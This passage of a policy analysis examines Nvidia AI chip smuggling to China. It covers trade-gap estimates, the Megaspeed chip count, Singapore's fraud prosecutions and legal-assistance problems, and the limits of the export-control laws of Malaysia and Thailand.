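Fisman and Wei ran into most of these problems. Their average gap was negative, so China appeared to import more from Hong Kong than Hong Kong exported to it. The likely cause was transit trade. Hong Kong's indirect exports to China were more than five times its direct exports, and Chinese customs officers seem to have recorded some of the indirect exports as Hong Kong goods. The gap turned positive when Fisman and Wei looked only at products with relatively more direct trade. They also had to drop some products from their comparison of quantities because China recorded weight where Hong Kong counted items.

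Transit trade can be a sign of evasion. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* that the share of goods reaching China through Hong Kong rose with the Chinese tariff, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind for AI servers. The six-digit customs codes that countries share do not distinguish a server full of H100s from an ordinary one, so AI servers cannot be separated from the much larger trade in computers. The nearest work is C4ADS's study of individual shipment records, which finds only chips that were named on a form. Grunewald and Fist make a rougher comparison, noting that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's few AI companies seemed likely to need. But Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing address, and a customer with an office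 in Singapore may have its servers delivered elsewhere.

Electricity supply also limits how many chips a country can run. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, applies this check to OBON, the reported Thai buyer in the Supermicro case. The $2.5 billion of servers OBON reportedly received would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The servers are therefore unlikely to have been running in Thailand, though this check can't show where they went.

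### The Megaspeed count

The best-known comparison of a company's chip imports with its installed chips involves Megaspeed. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) that the company imported between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, it counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

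The two numbers measure slightly different things. Bloomberg counted imports up to November, while Nvidia counted the equipment it found on its visits, so servers that had just arrived could be in one total but not the other. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found in them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". But Grunewald notes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

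Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). But Huang told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying it in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed let in American officials but not Nvidia.

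Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found a further $787 million of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed after the cut-off. Megaspeed reportedly also bought from Aivres, Inspur's American subsidiary, so the later chips may not have come directly from Nvidia. The US investigation was still open in mid-November, according to the Department of Justice.

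If the census finds every chip, Epoch AI will need to lower its estimate. Without Megaspeed, the hand calculation above gives about 435,000 H100e instead of 610,000. Other allegations could raise the estimate again. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two sources, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more chips than are on Epoch AI's entire list, though it is unclear how many of them Megaspeed itself bought.

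### How much missing laws contribute

All of these totals count chips that reached China, whatever the law in the countries they passed through. Epoch AI includes 1,776 H100s from the Hao Global case, which went through American warehouses. The totals would also include a chip that a trader in a transit country declared honestly and exported without breaking any local law. They leave out the much larger amount of computing power that Chinese companies may rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100e, most of it probably lawful.

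A trade gap at least points to a country, but it can miss shipments that are allowed because the country has no law against them. In the invented example, if a trader accurately declares servers and sends them to China without a local permit, the servers count toward the $100 million in recorded re-exports, not the unexplained $180 million.

To measure the effect of the laws themselves, researchers would need reliable figures from before and after a transit country starts to require permits for AI chips, similar to those for China's furniture tariffs. If the country's exports to China then fell, they would still have to check whether the chips were going through a neighbouring country instead. A count of alleged cases could mislead them, because a new law gives prosecutors more cases to bring, so the total could rise while smuggling fell.

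## Singapore: fraud charges, and evidence held in other countries

Singapore does not enforce the American chip controls, but by November 2026 its prosecutors had charged five people and six companies over servers that may have reached forbidden buyers. Most of the charges are for fraud or for handling the proceeds of fraud. Prosecutors can prove these charges without showing that the servers needed an American licence, but they must show that somebody lied, and much of the evidence for that is in other countries.

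### What Singapore will and will not enforce

In February 2025 members of Singapore's parliament asked ministers about reports that smugglers were using the country to get around American rules. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, replied that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The government still expects companies to take account of such controls where they apply, and promises to act against deception. Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits".

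The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the reasoning in the same debate, recorded in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). He said that any of the world's 200 or so countries could write its own export rules, and that Singapore has no duty to enforce them all. It enforces the controls that countries have agreed on jointly, and it wants to give Beijing and Washington the same answer.

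The ministers also disputed that a large share of Nvidia's chips passes through Singapore. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but goods delivered there made up less than 1 per cent. A contract signed in Singapore may therefore concern servers that never enter the country. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect those servers, but its police can still investigate what the buyer told the seller.

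The Ministry of Trade and Industry and Singapore Customs issued advisories to companies about unilateral controls in April and June 2025, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms*. The advisories were reminders of companies' duties under foreign law, and ignoring them is not an offence.

### What the Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers

Singapore has an export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Its control list follows those of four international groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. Anyone who exports listed goods or brokers their sale without a permit, or gives false information about them, can face criminal penalties.

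The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) lets a minister add any goods with both military and non-military uses to the list of controlled goods by publishing an order, so Singapore could probably control AI chips without a new law. But the ministers describe the American chip rules as unilateral and outside the international regimes that the Act follows. Wassenaar's list does include some very fast computers, so an older entry might already cover particular AI servers.

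The Act is less strict about goods that only pass through Singapore. Its definition of "export" excludes transhipped goods, meaning cargo that changes ships or planes in Singapore on a single set of papers, with a foreign sender, a foreign destination and no recipient in Singapore. Except for certain especially sensitive items, listed goods in transit or transhipment need a permit only if they stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days for air cargo or 45 days for sea cargo.

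According to Singapore Customs' *Legislation*, the Act's catch-all control covers unlisted goods only if they are intended or likely to be used for weapons of mass destruction. It therefore does not cover ordinary commercial servers.

None of the charges the police announced in July 2026 falls under this Act. When the investigation became public in February 2025, the police said Customs was looking for offences under two other laws, one on customs and one on imports and exports generally (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). The strategic goods law was probably a poor fit because prosecutors would have had to show that each server was on the list or meant for a weapons programme, which a fraud charge doesn't require.

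### Fraud by false representation

The main charges are under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to make a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly" (LawPlayer, *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position*). The false statement need not be material, meaning important enough to affect the other side's decision.

The fraud offence took effect in January 2020 and is adapted from Britain's Fraud Act 2006, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explains in *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act*. The older offence of cheating requires proof that the deception led the victim to act or refrain from acting. The newer offence does not, so prosecutors do not need a sales manager to testify that the supplier would have refused the order if it had known the truth.

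At a press conference on 3 March 2025, K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said that false customs documents about the servers' destination would have defrauded Singapore's own agencies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The charges, however, treat the server suppliers as the deceived party. Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* quotes charge sheets accusing the men of falsely stating that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee".

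Suppliers ask for such assurances largely because American law can punish them if the goods are diverted. Singapore is therefore prosecuting lies that matter mainly because of American rules, which Singapore itself does not enforce.

Prosecutors have to prove that the statement was false and that the accused made it or conspired with someone who did. They must also prove dishonesty or an intention to defraud, which may be the hardest part because the suppliers presumably received full payment. They do not have to prove that a supplier lost money or that a chip reached China. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both.

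### The charges so far

The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said did not come from any government. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 places and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Police said the third, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

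In March 2025 prosecutors told a court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). They charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, more than a year later. In *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the Singapore Police Force accuses Lim of conspiring with Wei and Woon to tell Dell that Aperia would be the end user of its servers.

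The police widened the case in July 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim each face eight fraud charges for allegedly deceiving three suppliers, Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025. All three also face money-laundering charges. Li is accused of telling Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to other companies. Prosecutors also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies, the first companies to face charges in the investigation. Police froze or seized assets worth about S$56 million.

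Wei pleaded not guilty that month, as Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. By late November 2026, there were no reports of a verdict against any defendant.

The case of the fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, may matter most for how far fraud law reaches. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), Shi held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. The two companies raised the number of firms before the courts to six. The police say that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, but not that Shi lied to a supplier. A money-laundering charge needs an underlying crime, which here is the alleged fraud on Dell and the others.

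The same sales may help to prove the original fraud. If Aperia resold the servers to two other companies, it was not the end user, whatever happened to the servers afterwards. Prosecutors might be able to prove the resale from invoices and bank records in Singapore, without tracing the servers abroad.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The February 2025 inquiry also covered Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia could not at first fully account for. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, on 12 November 2026. The US Commerce Department and the Department of Justice published a shorter one four days later.

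The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began looking into possible false declarations over the company's purchase of servers. The ministry says that no foreign government had asked them to, and that Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025. If so, two friendly governments investigated the same company for four months without sharing information, although in March Shanmugam had publicly asked for American help with the wider inquiry.

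On 24 June, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, in which American officials visit a buyer after delivery to check that the goods are at the stated location and with the stated user. Such visits need the host government's agreement and, unless local police use their own powers, the company's. The Home Affairs Ministry calls the June check voluntary, while the American agencies call it an "enforcement action". The agencies say they worked alongside Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, whom they describe as Megaspeed's chief executive. Singapore's police also interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport.

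According to the ministry, the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, so officials in Singapore could study Megaspeed's papers but probably saw few of its machines during the visit. Even where the machines are on site, an inspector has to tell a working server from a replica like those prosecutors describe in the American Supermicro case.

Singapore's police wanted to know whether the servers had been sent on from Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and those where they ended up, as well as information from Supermicro, which the ministry says gave limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's prosecuting authority, asked the American authorities to help get the Supermicro information. The police have repeated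 the request to the US Department of Justice and the FBI several times since September 2025. In November 2026 the ministry said Singapore had still received only limited help.

The American agencies do not mention these requests in their statement. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that when a Straits Times journalist asked about cooperation, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply and the Department of Justice pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Supermicro's co-founder. Those charges may be part of the explanation, because American prosecutors were probably preparing a case against people who worked at Supermicro while Singapore was asking for the company's records. Prosecutors are reluctant to share evidence that might warn a suspect. Neither government has given this as the reason.

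In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued her a stern warning, which Singapore uses as an alternative to prosecution, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Neither government mentions an American request to hold or extradite her, although the American investigation was still open. Reuters has been unable to reach Huang for comment, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026).

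Her role is hard to establish from company records. Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, reports that she left Megaspeed in November 2023, more than a year before American officials interviewed her as its chief executive. Megaspeed's current chairman, Tan Yong Pong, says the company takes its duties under American export law extremely seriously.

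Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025. Neither Singapore nor the United States has announced criminal charges against the company, though the United States moved to put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of his government's requests to Washington that "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). He added that the two governments were working on a mechanism that would let America "do its own enforcement". A week earlier he had offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026).

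### Asking another country for evidence or a suspect

Police forces often help each other informally, for example by looking up a company or talking to a witness. But an informal request cannot force a company to hand over its emails, and a court may refuse to admit documents obtained this way. Singapore's requests over Supermicro may have been informal, since the Home Affairs Ministry describes a meeting and repeated requests without calling any of them formal.

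The formal way to obtain evidence held in another country is mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a written request to the other country's designated office, setting out the suspected offence, the facts and the evidence wanted. Lawyers there check the request against the treaty between the two countries or, if there is none, against their own statute. If they accept it, they can ask a local court for a search warrant or an order to produce documents, and send the results in a form that the requesting country's courts will admit. The process can take many months.

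Extradition follows a similar process, but transfers a person instead of evidence. A court in the country where the suspect is staying decides whether the request meets the legal requirements, and a minister usually makes the final decision.

A request for extradition or mutual legal assistance can fail because of dual criminality, the rule that a country extradites a person only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Many countries apply the same test to mutual legal assistance, at least when the police would need compulsory powers, because a judge generally can't issue a search warrant for evidence of conduct that is legal locally.

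Courts usually compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences. An American smuggling charge can therefore match Singapore's fraud offence if the facts in the American request would amount to fraud in Singapore. The table applies this test to four ways servers might go from Singapore to China without an American licence. In all four, the servers are not on Singapore's control list and nobody has lied to customs.

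| What happened in Singapore | Crime in the US? | Crime in Singapore? |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer tells the supplier that it will keep the servers, but plans to send them to China | Yes | Yes, fraud |
| A dealer who knows about that lie buys the servers and sends them on | Yes | Yes, money laundering |
| A buyer gets servers from a seller who never asks who will use them, and knowingly breaks the American rules by sending them to China | Yes | Probably not |
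| A buyer truthfully says that the servers are for its own use, then a year later knowingly breaks the American rules by selling them to China | Yes | Probably not |

In the first two cases, Singapore could search an office or surrender a suspect at the United States' request. In the other two, a Singaporean court would probably have to release the suspect, and a bank could decline to hand over the account records. American officials could still ask for a voluntary check, but a company with something to hide can refuse.

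An extradition may also cover fewer offences than the prosecutors want. Under the rule of speciality, a country may try an extradited suspect only for the offences for which the other country agreed to the surrender. If Singapore extradited a trader for lying to a supplier but not for the unlicensed export, the United States could try the trader only for the lie.

Singapore's own requests to the United States should not have this problem, because deceiving a supplier with false statements is also a crime in the United States. A gap in US law therefore does not explain why Singapore received so little help over Supermicro. Dual criminality removes only one reason to refuse a request, and a government can still put its own investigation first.

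Extraditing the six absent Megaspeed suspects would also be difficult. Countries extradite people to stand trial or serve a sentence, but generally not for questioning. Singapore would therefore have to charge the six first, which may require the evidence it cannot get. Some countries, including China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

### Fraud law as a substitute for an export offence

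Asked in March 2025 whether Singapore would tighten its laws, Shanmugam replied, "We have the laws." The minister said the difficulty was enforcement, because the servers pass through a chain of countries and each can enforce only its own law. He did not rule out changes if the investigation turned up more facts.

In favour of this position, fraud law can reach some deals that an export offence would miss, such as a purchase negotiated in Singapore for servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Money laundering charges based on the fraud can also reach later buyers who never spoke to the supplier. Fraud law also suits Singapore's wish to treat every trading partner alike, because the offence is the same whether the deceived supplier is American or Chinese.

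A fraud charge needs a lie, and buyers usually lie only when someone asks them a question. If a careless supplier doesn't ask, or a buyer decides to divert the chips only after an honest purchase, prosecutors have no fraud to charge. The supplier also holds much of the evidence and may not want to help. Singapore treats Supermicro as a victim in the Aperia case but complains about its lack of cooperation in the Megaspeed investigation. In the United States, prosecutors accuse Supermicro's co-founder of helping a different buyer place false orders, which the co-founder denies. It would be awkward to treat a supplier as a victim if it knew the truth all along, even though the offence does not require anyone to have believed the false statement.

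An export offence would also change what the police have to prove. If Singapore required a permit for every AI server leaving the country, even those going to Malaysia, its own customs records would show that a company had shipped servers without one. Officers could also hold the cargo at the port, whereas a fraud investigation often starts after the servers have gone. Under the present law, if a company declares Malaysia as the final destination, the police have to show that the declaration was false when the company made it. They probably could not show this in the Megaspeed case.

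A permit requirement would help less if the smuggler applied for a permit. The application would name a Malaysian data centre, perhaps a real one, and Singapore would grant it. The offence would then be lying to the permit office instead of to Dell, and the police would still need records from Malaysia to prove it. The requirement would catch companies that ship without a permit or openly declare that their servers are going to China, but against a well-prepared liar it would add little to Singapore's existing fraud offence.

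## Malaysia, Thailand and other transit countries: which laws apply to AI chips

Some of the servers in Singapore's fraud cases went on to Malaysia, and their final destination is unknown. Malaysia has taken a different approach from Singapore by requiring permits for AI chips that leave or pass through the country, under a law against trade in weapons of mass destruction. This closed part of the legal gap, but a court might not convict someone who openly shipped chips to an ordinary Chinese company. Some other transit countries have almost no laws that fit AI chips, while others have most of what a prosecutor would need.

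### Malaysian law before July 2025

In June 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), MITI said that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", but also that circumventing export controls was illegal. Since Malaysia did not control the servers, the ministry presumably meant other countries' controls, which Malaysian police have no power to enforce. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that Malaysia later found no evidence of illicit chip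 trading in the case.

Malaysia's export control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, distinguishes "strategic items", which are on an official list, from unlisted items. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Act, requires a permit to export a strategic item or move one through Malaysia, whatever the customer plans to do with it. The trade minister can add any goods to the list by publishing an order in the government gazette.

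Unlisted items fall under section 12, the Act's catch-all control. An exporter must give the authorities 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to believe that the goods will or may serve a "restricted activity", or if the authorities have told it so. The authorities then decide whether the export may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or participation in transactions with people engaged in such work. Training a commercial chatbot would not normally be a restricted activity.

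### The directive of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, less than a month after the ministry's statement, the Strategic Trade Controller, who runs the permit system, applied section 12 to AI chips. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) treats powerful AI chips and computers that contain them as unlisted items with a possible use in a restricted activity.

The performance thresholds come from the American rules. As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, the main Malaysian category, 3U090, mirrors the American category 3A090. It covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and some slower chips with a high performance density. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit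 numbers just reaches the threshold:

300 × 16 = 4,800

An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion such operations a second, so it scores almost 16,000. The main category excludes chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

MITI has described the new duty in three different ways. On the day of the directive, it announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that every export, transshipment and transit of these chips now needed a permit. The directive requires companies to act in fewer situations but covers more chips. MITI then published an *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, which sets out a procedure for companies.

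| Document | Chips covered | When a company must act |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | High-performance chips of US origin | Every export, transhipment or transit needs a permit |
| Directive | Chips above the thresholds, from any country | The company gives 30 days' notice if it knows of a weapons use or has reasonable grounds to suspect one |
| Guideline | The same as the directive | The company sends in a form 30 days ahead if the chip meets the thresholds, or if it cannot tell |

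Under the guideline, MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat assesses the form and tells the company whether it needs a permit. The form asks for the end user, final destination and intended use, and whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export. The guideline also applies the rules in free industrial and commercial zones, where companies handle goods that may never formally enter the Malaysian market. MITI's warning signs for companies include a newly founded buyer placing a large order and a data centre that wants an unusually high number of chips for no clear purpose.

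Permit applicants must also supply a re-export licence from the country of origin. A trader sending American chips to China would therefore have to show Malaysian officials the American licence, if US rules require one. This gives the American rule effect in Malaysia without making it Malaysian law. The requirement affects only companies that apply, but a company that fails to apply risks a Malaysian penalty as well as an American one.

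Section 12 better suits MITI's September 2025 directive, which covers goods usable in nuclear weapons and missiles. MITI described its July 2025 directive on AI chips as a way to close "regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to the list of strategic items. Malaysia still described the chips as unlisted when it notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure in July 2026. According to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), the government justified the restriction by citing Security Council Resolution 1540 and the exceptions in trade law for security and for protecting life and health.

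### Would the directive hold up in court?

Suppose a Malaysian company sends servers with H100 chips to a Chinese internet company that uses them for advertising. The Malaysian company declares the contents and destination correctly but does not notify MITI. Under the directive's wording, it seems to have committed no offence unless it knew or had reason to suspect that somebody would use the chips for weapons.

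In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion does not have to give notice. Baker McKenzie considered it unclear how closely MITI would police sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI uses. The later guideline asks for a form in every case, but it cannot create a criminal offence that the Act does not contain.

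A defendant could also argue that the controller exceeded the powers of the office. The Act lets the minister decide, by published order, which goods always need a permit. The controller relied instead on powers to deal with unlisted items, issue directives on export screening and do anything incidental to those tasks. If these powers allowed the controller to require a permit for every powerful chip, the minister's list would hardly matter.

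Section 12 also applies when the authorities have informed a person that an item "will or may" serve a restricted activity. A powerful chip may help to design a nuclear weapon, which is one of the reasons BIS gave for the American controls. Prosecutors could reply that the controller informed every exporter of this by publishing the directive. W. Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025) quotes lawyers at Wong & Partners, a Malaysian member firm of Baker McKenzie, who take a similar view of what exporters must do. They say that a company cannot plead ignorance if it has not checked its customer, because MITI has already given notice.

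This is probably the government's best argument, but the directive undermines it by leaving out the part about informing people and tying the duty to what the exporter knows or reasonably suspects. If a court accepted the argument, the authorities could control almost any useful technology by announcing that it might help a weapons programme. Since the law is criminal and carries prison terms, judges may prefer the narrower reading.

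The government has a stronger case if the buyer has links to weapons work. Restricted activities include transactions with people engaged in such work, so a prosecutor might not have to prove what the chips were for. Selling servers to a Chinese institute that also does research for the nuclear forces could be enough, if the exporter knew about the research or had reason to suspect it.

Prosecutors may also be able to bring a case without relying on section 12. Several of the directive's categories cover goods that are "specified in" or "described in" an existing entry on the list of strategic items and also exceed the new thresholds. A server that meets the older entry is already a strategic item and needs a permit regardless of its use. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check whether their goods meet an existing entry. This route could allow a prosecution that would fail under section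 12, though it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement in June 2025 that AI servers were not controlled.

In the 2010 bill, the duty to give notice under section 12 applied only to exports, although the penalty clause also mentioned transhipment and transit. Amendments to the Act took effect in September 2017, according to Conventus Law (2017). MITI now describes the duty as covering all three, so defendants may no longer be able to argue that it covers only exports.

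An individual who commits the offence intentionally or knowingly faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved if there was no intention or knowledge. Under the bill, the lower maximums apply when the exporter did not know that shipping without a permit was unlawful. Prosecutors would still have to show that the duty to notify applied.

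Many cases may never reach a judge. Since 2022, Malaysian authorities have been able to settle the less serious section 12 offences for a payment instead of prosecuting, as a presentation published by Singapore Customs (2022) shows. Even a company with a good legal argument may prefer to pay rather than go to court, which would leave the directive untested.

The government could remove most of these doubts by putting AI chips on the list of strategic items, which would make a permit compulsory for every buyer and every use. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes changes to the Act that MITI consulted on in early 2025. They would let the minister update the list without a gazette order, give officers wider powers to inspect goods and digital records, and give the courts clearer rules for admitting digital evidence. MITI aimed to have the changes in force by January 2026 if the legislation passed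 in time.

### What Malaysia still does not control

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act regulates goods leaving the country or passing through it. In its *FAQ* on the Act, the trade ministry (MITI) writes that the law "does not provide control over importation activity", so the ministry cannot use it to require import permits. Importers still have to make a customs declaration, but nobody has to tell the government which data centre will house the servers.

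A sale inside Malaysia is not an export. An importer can resell a rack of servers to a local company with Chinese owners without notifying MITI, even though the American rules may treat the sale as a regulated transfer. The directive applies to the new owner if it then sends the servers abroad, but by then MITI may have lost track of who bought them.

In Malaysia, brokers have to register only if they deal in strategic items that may be used in a restricted activity. AI chips are not on the list of strategic items, so a dealer in Kuala Lumpur who arranges for servers to go straight from Taiwan to China probably does not need to register. In Singapore, by contrast, anyone who lied to the supplier in a deal like this could be charged with fraud.

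Renting out chips is mostly unregulated too. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users, as Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, but these are commercial conditions that the Malaysian police cannot enforce.

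The lawyers at Wong & Partners thought cloud services and remote processing for foreign customers might still attract scrutiny, because the Act's definition of an export includes sending technology abroad. But "technology" there means information or software for designing, making or using another item, and the results of a customer's calculation don't necessarily qualify. Even if they did, the notice requirement would still depend on a link to weapons.

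Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could give officials information that the Strategic Trade Act does not require companies to provide.

### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

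Customs officers have stopped at least two large shipments since the directive. On 5 June 2026 they inspected the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 server units with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million. The papers described the goods as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit destination. According to The Straits Times, the airport's customs director said the servers were bound for another Asian country and needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act.

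On 15 October officers found another 30 servers there, declared as electric components and worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million). Customs believes the same syndicate was behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the June shipment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials did not name the origin or final destination of the October shipment, and have not said publicly that either shipment was going to China. In both cases they called in a Malaysian company to help with the investigation. There were no reports of charges by early December 2026.

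The October servers were worth RM1.7 million each on average, more than twice as much as the June servers, so they may have held newer chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the two seizures total about 800 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling to China through 2025.

In both cases the papers were allegedly false, so prosecutors could rely on customs law without mentioning weapons. The seizures are therefore a poor test of the directive, even though customs cited the Strategic Trade Act. They may still show that the permit requirement works in practice, because it gives traders who need a permit a reason to hide what they are shipping, and hiding it is an offence that customs officers understand well. But officers catch these traders only if they inspect the shipment. If it is unclear whether goods need a permit, customs will let the export go ahead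 while officials evaluate the goods, according to MITI's FAQ.

### The request for importers' names

The Megaspeed affair showed how little the Malaysian government knows about who holds the chips. On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later MITI clarified that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space were routine and did not clear the company. The ministry was also working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported the chips and, if so, whether that was lawful. Teoh reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

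After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The Strategic Trade Act would not help much in enforcing this. It lets the minister designate prohibited end users, but the ban then covers sending them goods through export, transhipment or transit, not renting them a server hall in Malaysia. Operators probably have a stronger reason to obey because they risk losing their own access to American chips.

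On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. The minister wanted to use the names to track shipments, and argued that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules if "we don't even know who are importing these chips", The News International reports.

The complaint is partly fair. Washington and Nvidia know more than Malaysia about who has ordered chips, and Malaysian import rules don't require the buyer to identify the final user. But Malaysian government records include at least some importers. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. A list from Washington would add companies whose paperwork describes the goods vaguely. It would probably not reveal later resales within Malaysia, unless the seller or the American authorities had tracked them.

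### Thailand

Thailand's main relevant law is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019, which took effect in January 2020. The Commerce Ministry's Department of Foreign Trade administers it. The Act covers exports, re-exports, transit, transhipment and brokering, so it applies to most of the steps by which servers might pass through the country. But it is about goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and its catch-all provision also depends on such a use.

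OBON, the Thai firm that Bloomberg identified as the buyer in the Supermicro case, faces no American charges. If the servers passed through Thailand, a Thai prosecutor would have to show either that they were on Thailand's control list or that the exporter knew or suspected they would be used for weapons. Proving that the final buyers were Chinese AI companies would probably not be enough.

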